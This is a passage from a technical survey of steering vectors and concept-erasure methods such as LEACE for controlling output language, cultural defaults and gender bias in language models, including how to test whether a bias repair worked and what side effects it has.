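### What steering does to the answers

An earlier steering method kept Llama in the right language slightly more often but cut its accuracy on MultiQ from 64.4% to 52.8% when question and answer were in the same language. ReCoVeR reduced it only to 61.3%. On MMLU exam questions in five languages, ReCoVeR changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. However, Llama only had to give the letter of the right option, so this result doesn't measure how well it explains things in those languages.

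The rise in correct answers in the table is also less impressive than it looks, because an answer in the wrong language scores zero however good it is. With plain ReCoVeR, Llama's pass rate on non-English prompts nearly tripled, but its correct answers rose by only about half. A smaller share of the answers in the right language seems to have been correct, though the comparison is rough because the pass rate counts lines rather than answers. With ReCoVeR+, the proportional increase in correct answers was much closer to the increase in the pass rate.

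Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, measured the cost at different strengths. The study had Qwen 3.5-2B answer 200 school science questions in English, and tried to make it reason in Chinese:

| Method | Reasoning in Chinese | Correct | Valid final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 70.5% | 85.5% | 99.0% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 80.5% | 87.0% |
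| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under moderate steering, 92.5% of the valid answers were correct, so most of the drop in accuracy came from replies without a definite choice. A developer who checked only the output language would have chosen the strong setting, which made every answer unusable.

The same study gives good evidence that the direction controls the output language. At one layer, steering English prompts towards Chinese produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, so a difference in script can't be the whole explanation. But ablating the direction in early and middle layers hardly affected Chinese replies, and only ablating it at the last layer turned most of the text into English. The model must therefore represent its output language in other ways too.

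Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. In Llama-3.1-8B, 36.5% of the outputs steered from Chinese to English reached the target language without heavy repetition, compared with 13.7% in the opposite direction. These figures include many unsuitable layers and strengths, so they indicate how carefully a developer must choose these settings rather than how well the best ones work. In a separate test with Qwen 3.5-2B, instructing the model to answer in Chinese succeeded 83% of the time, steering succeeded 90% of the time, and combining them succeeded 95% of the time.

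### Languages with little training data

Steering can make a model write in the requested language more often without making its answers more accurate. When users asked Llama for answers in Swahili, ReCoVeR raised the language pass rate from 38.6% to 72.4%, but correct answers fell from 22.2% to 13.1%. For Basque, the pass rate rose from 48.1% to 92.1%, while correct answers fell from 16.2% to 13.7%. ReCoVeR+ raised correct answers to 25.8% in Swahili and 23.9% in Basque, although its module was not trained on either language. It did not improve accuracy in every model. In Gemma, ReCoVeR+ got only 7.6% of Basque answers right, half as many as ReCoVeR.

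An informal experiment in 2024 used concept activation vectors to switch the output language of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The experimenter trained a classifier at each layer to tell English requests from French ones, then shifted the hidden states until the classifiers gave the target language a high probability. When steered towards English, the model answered a French question about baking cookies entirely in English. It answered the English version of the question, when steered towards French, with French phrases followed by English translations in brackets. Steering towards Arabic produced only fragments, and the model also struggled when the prompt asked for Arabic. The experimenter concluded that steering can switch between abilities a model already has but can't create new ones.

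That conclusion fits the Swahili results, but the Arabic test doesn't establish it. A version of Llama-3 with extra training in Arabic could write rather repetitive Arabic when asked, but steering it from English into Arabic still produced gibberish. At least part of the failure must therefore come from the vectors or the way the experimenter applied them. The evidence is also limited to a few sample replies, with no benchmark results.

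Finding a vector is a separate problem for languages with few translations. *LangFIR* (2026) uses text from a single language to find language features, so it doesn't need parallel sentences. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors transfer between related languages, so a language with few translations might be able to use a related language's vector. Neither approach would supply knowledge that the model lacks.

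### English defaults in another language

The model has the knowledge to answer the pumpkin question correctly but doesn't use it. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how common this is with two-option questions, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here". They compared English questions that began "I live in Turkey" with Turkish questions that named no country, and did the same for other countries. The share of locally appropriate answers was higher when the question named the country, by 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 in Gemma 2 27B. Some of this gap is reasonable, since a question in French may come from Belgium or Senegal.

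Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, compared ways of making an English prompt yield the answers typical of German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The study concentrated on facts with more than one defensible answer, such as the citizenship of Boris Spassky, a chess champion who moved from the Soviet Union to France. It asked Gemma 3 12B each question ten times at each of two randomness settings, and used the frequency of each answer as an estimate of its probability. The difference between the English answers P and the other language's answers Q is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

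JSD = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ), where M = (P + Q)/2

The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same frequencies and 1 if they have no answer in common. If English prompts gave "Russia" eight times and "France" twice, and Spanish prompts did the reverse, the distance would be 0.53.

Manev tried four interventions. The simplest was a prompt that told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in the target country. The second was a steering vector, computed as the average difference between hidden states for the answer preferred in the target language and the answer preferred in English. The other two were LoRA adapters, trained to prefer one answer over another. One learned from the same factual pairs as the steering vector, and the other from separate questions about everyday culture. The table shows the distance to the target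 language's answers for the set of pairs that gave the most reliable results:

| Target | No change | Prompt | Steering | Adapter, facts | Adapter, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.522 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 | 0.439 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.428 |

Every method moved the answers in the intended direction, and the prompt worked best in all three languages. The changes were statistically significant for Bulgarian and German but not for Spanish. With only about 25 test subjects per language, small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

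The methods differed more in their side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, steering changed the distance by 0.018 on average, the prompt by 0.003 and the adapters by 0.002. In one setting, the Bulgarian steering vector made the answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for 36.

Manev also tested whether the changes carried over to 50 everyday questions per country, all in English, such as whether dinner in Spain is at about 7 or 10 in the evening. The unmodified model chose the local option 32.7% of the time. The prompt raised this to 86.0%, but steering (33.3%) and the adapter trained on facts (32.7%) made almost no difference.

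This last comparison favours the prompt, which tells the model to answer as a typical Spaniard, because the questions are about what is typical in Spain. The steering vectors came from a small set of facts about particular people and places. Some of the questions were also deliberately stereotypical, so a high score may partly reflect a greater tendency to use national stereotypes. Veselovsky and colleagues found that when models wrote stories, naming the country made the stories more alike and more stereotyped. In four of five languages, GPT-4o rated Gemma 2 9B's stories as less stereotyped when the model was steered than when the country was named.

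Manev concludes that the inconsistency comes at least partly from which answer the model selects, rather than from what it knows. However, Manev changed only answers to English prompts. A Bulgarian speaker who gets American answers to Bulgarian questions has the opposite problem, and a fix for that would need to be tested on Bulgarian prompts.

### Whether a language vector changes the content

Manev's steering vectors represent preferred answers, not languages. More direct tests in other studies show that a vector that identifies a language mostly doesn't bring out local knowledge.

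Veselovsky and colleagues built one vector by subtracting English questions from their translations, and another by subtracting questions without a country from the same questions with one. Averaged over five countries, Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer 56% of the time without steering, 64% with the translation vector and 72% with the country vector. Guessing would give 50%. The translation vector therefore had about half the effect of the country vector.

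Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, got weaker results with language vectors from FLORES. They added the vectors to Qwen2.5-72B and several smaller models while the models answered questions about local customs. The largest gain for any region was 1.5 percentage points, the average gain for each configuration was below 0.5 points, and some regions got worse. Random vectors had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-72B, so the language vectors did influence its answers, but they didn't reliably improve them. The method also used the same Spanish vector for Mexico and Ecuador, so the vector couldn't represent differences between the two countries.

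*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) compared a vector towards English with a vector for stated cultural context in Gemma 3 12B. The two were closely aligned in shallower layers but nearly at right angles in deeper ones, where the context vector worked best. In a version of the model with multilingual instruction tuning, steering towards English in a middle layer raised accuracy on general exam questions from 59.7% to 59.9% and lowered it on cultural questions from 46.9% to 46.5%. The context vector raised accuracy on the cultural questions to 48.1%.

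These differences are small, but they suggest that the two goals conflict. Schut and colleagues' finding that English-derived vectors steer best across languages also suggests that models rely on English-like states for useful work. Pushing a model away from English might therefore reduce its general knowledge. Han and colleagues balanced the two goals better by steering towards English at layer 20 and towards the local context at layer 28. This reduced the share of answers associated with the United States or Britain by up to 4%, but didn't remove the preference.

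### Using the bias measure as the remedy

None of these studies tests whether a probe that detects language bias can also correct it. ReCoVeR and Srivastav's language axis are derived from hidden states for text in known languages and evaluated on the language and quality of the output. Neither study measures latent language, so neither shows whether steering a model's English-like states toward French would make it serve French speakers better. The studies also don't test whether a language vector would stop a model from discounting Russian documents or judging people by their dialect.

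The nearest example concerns culture. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoder features to build a profile for each of 22 countries, then compared model responses with these profiles. When creative-writing prompts named no country, 33.1% of Gemma-2-9B's responses were closest to the United States profile and 26.9% to the United Kingdom's. Steering with vectors made from the profiles reduced the paper's index of concentration, which is 0 when all countries are equally common, from 0.333 to 0.051.

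That fall is partly a result of the test's design. Steering moves hidden states towards the same profiles that the index uses, and the researchers steered towards each of the 22 countries in turn, so any steering that worked would spread the responses out. As a separate check, two other language models judged which responses were more faithful to the intended culture. They preferred steering to a prompt that stated the user's country in 48% of comparisons and preferred the prompt in 24%. For Egypt, however, they preferred the prompt in 11 of 25 comparisons and steering in 5.

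## Checking that a repair worked

The obvious way to check a repair is to run the original gender probe again. If the repair removed the probe's own direction, this check can't fail. With v of length one,

h′ · v = (h − (h · v) v) · v = h · v − (h · v)(v · v) = 0

for every hidden state h, whatever else h contains. The result would also be zero if v were a random direction that had nothing to do with gender. Affine editing gives the constant b instead of zero, which is just as uninformative.

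In the earlier example with v = (0.6, 0.8), ablation moves the nurse to (−1.6, 1.2) and the electrician to (1.6, −1.2). Both now have a projection of zero onto v, but they are still 4 units apart, and a probe along (0.8, −0.6) scores them −2 and 2. We can't use the original probe to tell whether that remaining difference is related to gender.

Gender information can remain after the repair along other directions, or in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can detect. If the repair edits only one layer or one token, later layers may restore the information, for instance by copying it from the hidden state of an earlier word.

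### Word embeddings after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this problem in two sets of debiased word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the first set by removing the gender projection from every word whose definition doesn't involve gender. The second set came from a training method that concentrated gender information in one coordinate, which users could then drop.

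Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender lean, half of them female, and had an algorithm sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without seeing any labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table shows how often each method recovered a word's original lean:

| Test | Projection removed: before | After | Gender in one coordinate: before | After |
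|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Removing one direction hardly changes most distances between words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Some of the surviving pattern may reflect topic rather than gender. The words most strongly associated with men included "rookie" and "training camp", and those most strongly associated with women included "petite" and "bra", so an algorithm could partly have separated sport from clothing. Even so, a program that screens CVs could use such words to favour men without using the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

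### Repeating the projection

One response is to remove more directions. *Null It Out* (2020) describes iterative null-space projection, which fits a linear classifier for gender, removes its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until new classifiers perform close to chance.

How many rounds this takes depends on which directions are removed. In the earlier two-axis example, the group averages differ by 2 units on each axis, and the second axis is noisier. Removing the best detector's direction leaves the averages about 1.8 units apart, and a fresh probe still reaches an AUC of 0.66. If we remove the difference in means instead, the averages coincide and a fresh linear probe does no better than chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for real word vectors. One projection along the difference in means blocked linear classifiers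 about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

Repeated projection can do a lot of damage. *LEACE* (2023) used 20 rounds of projection to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's hidden states. This eliminated 360 dimensions, and classifiers could still partly recover the parts of speech. The paper's own method eliminated 17 dimensions.

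### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is based on a proof about when linear removal is complete. If two groups have exactly the same average hidden state, no linear predictor of group membership can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The converse is also true.

A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average hidden state. With a convex loss, variation around that average never lowers the expected loss. So if both groups have the same average state, no linear predictor can do better than one that gives everyone the same output.

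Many edits can make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. For two groups, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · Δ)] Δ, where w = Σ⁻¹Δ

Here μ is the overall average, and Δ and Σ are again the difference in means and the covariance. LEACE therefore measures gender with the best linear detector, w, but removes it along the difference in means, Δ. In the two-axis example, a state's being 3 units from the average along the noisy axis is only weak evidence of gender. Removing the state's projection onto the difference in means moves it by 2.1 units, whereas LEACE moves it by 0.4. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE, for data with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction.

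The guarantee applies only to linear predictors and the data used to fit the edit. Suppose that, along some direction, half of women's hidden states are at −2, half are at 2, and men's are all at 0. Both groups average zero, but squaring the values gives 4 for women and 0 for men, which separates the groups perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both limits on face images, using hidden representations from four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. After LEACE, a new linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as LEACE guarantees. On new images, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90. Language models may differ, but linear probes could well recover more after a typical gender direction is erased, because the linear information left behind grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number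 of examples. The study had tens of thousands of images for 768 dimensions, and a few hundred contrast pairs in 4,096 dimensions would give a much less precise estimate of the averages.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a neural network classifier to remove information that a linear projection misses. However, *LEACE* notes that earlier nonlinear methods built to block one type of classifier didn't work well against others. It conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier is, in general, impossible without damaging the hidden states.

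LEACE doesn't guarantee fair behaviour either. The researchers tested it on a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's hidden states for short biographies. They measured bias as the gap between the shares of women and men in each profession whose profession the classifier predicted correctly, combined across professions. Editing the hidden states reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited states, the gap rose to 0.158, erasing about two thirds of the improvement. A developer who fine-tunes a language model after repairing it might lose the improvement in the same way.

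A good result on these biographies would be only limited evidence that a repair worked. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to validate a method for removing gender, because a method can succeed using only features tied to particular tokens.

### When gender and profession go together

A score can also reveal gender within a profession even when the averages for women and men are equal. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a set of texts are nurses, and a linear score is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. The women's average is 0.8 and the men's is 0.2. Adding 0.6 to every man's score makes the averages equal, but a male nurse then scores 1.6 and a female nurse 1.0, so the score now reveals gender among nurses.

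He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when gender and profession are associated. A linear edit that equalises the overall averages must then either remove the linear information about profession or leave gender linearly readable within at least one profession. Contrast pairs avoid the problem during fitting because every profession appears equally often with each gender, but natural biographies lack this balance. A tester who uses natural text should therefore also measure the probe's AUC within each profession.

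### A fresh probe on fresh data

A convincing internal check requires training a new probe after the repair, on texts that weren't used in the repair. The tester should try both a linear probe and a small neural network, and repeat the procedure on the unedited model for comparison. If the AUC is 0.87 on the unedited model and 0.85 on the repaired one, the repair has removed very little of the signal, even if the original probe's reading is now zero.

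Which texts to test on depends on what the repair was meant to remove. A model still needs to represent gender in "My sister is a nurse", so a high AUC on sentences with gender markers doesn't mean the repair failed. To check for stereotypes, the tester can label professions as female- or male-dominated, fit the probe on neutral sentences about some of them, and test it on sentences about others. Gonen and Goldberg likewise tested their classifier on words it hadn't been trained on.

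The test set also has to be large enough, because a small one can miss gender information that remains and make the repair look better than it is. Under the formula for chance results that Hai and Li use, a tester with 100 held-out texts has an 80% chance of detecting gender only if the probe's true AUC is about 0.64 or higher. The same chance of detecting an AUC of 0.55, like those that remained in the face images, requires about 800 texts.

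The tester should repeat the check at later layers, since the information may return there. To remove a concept from a whole model, *LEACE* fits an edit at the first layer, passes the edited states to the next layer, fits a new edit there, and repeats this through the last layer. Fitting all the edits to the original model at once may leave some of the concept in place, because each edit changes the states that later layers receive.

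### Testing the answers

Even if no probe can detect gender in the hidden states, the developer still has to test the model's output, because the probes may have missed information that the model uses. The test questions should not be ones used to fit the direction or choose its layer and strength. They should also have a different format from those questions, since gains on one benchmark often shrink on another.

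The test should include open-ended writing as well as multiple choice. Bouchouchi and colleagues' fine-tuned models showed less bias in short continuations but not in stories. For each profession, the tester can count female, male and neutral characters in several kinds of text, with and without the repair. The tester should also vary the wording and include some prompts that encourage stereotypes, because a repair may work only when the prompt is neutral.

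Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the improvement comes from general disruption, such as the model writing less coherently or not mentioning people.

### Side effects on other behaviour

Developers often check for damage with a general-knowledge test such as MMLU. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested for a much wider range of side effects in *SteeringSafety*. They applied five steering methods to instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured the results on 18 datasets.

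They used BBQ to measure stereotyping and ToxiGen to measure agreement with toxic statements about social groups. For each one, they measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score steering closed:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

An increase from 80% to 84% closes 20% of the gap to 100%. Even the successful attempts to reduce bias closed less than 20% of it, possibly because the models already scored well.

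To measure side effects, they squared the change on each unrelated dataset, averaged the squares and took the square root, so that gains and losses wouldn't cancel out. For example, a loss of 6 points on one dataset and a gain of 2 on another would give about 4.5. The table shows the side effects of steering against bias, combined across models and methods. The last column is the share of the squared changes that made the behaviour worse:

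| Behaviour | Typical change (points) | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour, such as flattering the user | 3.7 | 67% |
| Moral judgement | 3.4 | 93% |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 3.1 | 76% |
| Hallucination | 2.2 | 52% |
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 85% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.7 | 87% |

These changes are small, but so are the gains. If a model starts at 85%, closing 20% of the gap to 100% adds only 3 points. Reasoning changed much less than social behaviour or moral judgement, so testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

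Reducing one kind of bias can also increase another. When Siu and colleagues steered Qwen only on prompts that resembled the target, reducing stereotyping on BBQ sometimes increased agreement with toxic statements. This conditional steering generally reduced side effects for other targets, but it worked poorly for bias. The bias prompts looked so much like ordinary requests that the method often steered when it shouldn't have.

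In the study, the models gave answers of at most 64 tokens and had to respond without reasoning first, so side effects in long conversations could be larger or smaller.

Some of the damage may come from the removal method rather than the loss of the concept. *LEACE* removed information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, and the model's error in predicting ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. Likewise, poor performance after a gender repair doesn't prove that the model needed gender for the task.

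### A feature that increased the bias it was named after

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early study of side effects in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, and added each one to the model's hidden states at strengths from −20 to 20. General knowledge scores changed relatively little at strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

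One feature was active in text that discussed gender bias, so the researchers labelled it "gender bias awareness". Increasing its strength from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The contexts in which a feature is active therefore don't show what increasing its strength will do, and a repair based on the feature's label could make bias worse.

Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, give sample completions of a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model produced several versions, some with "she" and one with "he". At a steering strength of 5, it used only "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it did not follow the request and produced text about men in elementary teaching.

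The study had more promising results with two other features, one for neutrality and impartiality and one for multiple perspectives. Adding either feature tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. The multiple-perspectives feature left BBQ accuracy about the same, but the neutrality feature lowered it slightly, so some of its reduction in bias may have come with a loss of correct answers. All the bias tests were multiple choice. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

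### Over-correction

A large enough repair can reverse a model's bias instead of removing it, as Cyberey and colleagues found with pronoun preferences in Qwen-1.8B. Measures that ignore the sign of the bias can hide this. Suppose the output score for "nurse" changes from +0.6, which is strongly female, to −0.3. This lowers the average absolute score, which looks like an improvement, but the model now associates "nurse" with men. Testers should report the signed score for each profession before and after the repair.

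Over-correction can also make a model ignore what the user has said, for example by continuing with "he" after "my sister, who is an electrician". On sentences that make a person's gender explicit, the repaired model should get the pronouns right as often as the original did.

Testers using BBQ should report accuracy separately for questions whose answers are in the text, because an over-corrected model would reply "not enough information" to too many of them.

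### When gender should change the answer

In medicine, removing gender information from a model can directly harm patients. A doctor who sees a young woman with sudden abdominal pain has to consider an ectopic pregnancy, and a model that treats the patient's sex as irrelevant could miss it. Differences between a model's medical answers for women and men are therefore not enough to show bias.

He and colleagues measured how much diagnostic information is lost when a medically relevant attribute is removed, although they studied image models and the attribute wasn't gender. They used LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from representations of X-rays, then tested how well probes could detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. The linear probe's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUC of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic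 information was still present in a nonlinear form.

Some of the linear probe's drop in performance was arguably desirable, because detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung is a shortcut. But its AUC also fell from 0.886 to 0.808 on images without a tube, where that shortcut wasn't available, so the edit had also removed useful information.

Removing only the differences between images with the same diagnosis worked better. The linear probe kept an AUC of 0.865, and an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube about as well as after ordinary LEACE (AUC 0.767 versus 0.771). A developer could try the same approach with gender by removing the differences between women and men with the same diagnosis.

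For a medical model, the tester needs two sets of paired cases that differ only in the patient's sex. Doctors have judged that the answer should stay the same in one set, such as requests for pain relief after the same operation, and change in the other, such as the case of abdominal pain. A repair that makes the answers identical within every pair in both sets has removed medical knowledge along with the bias.
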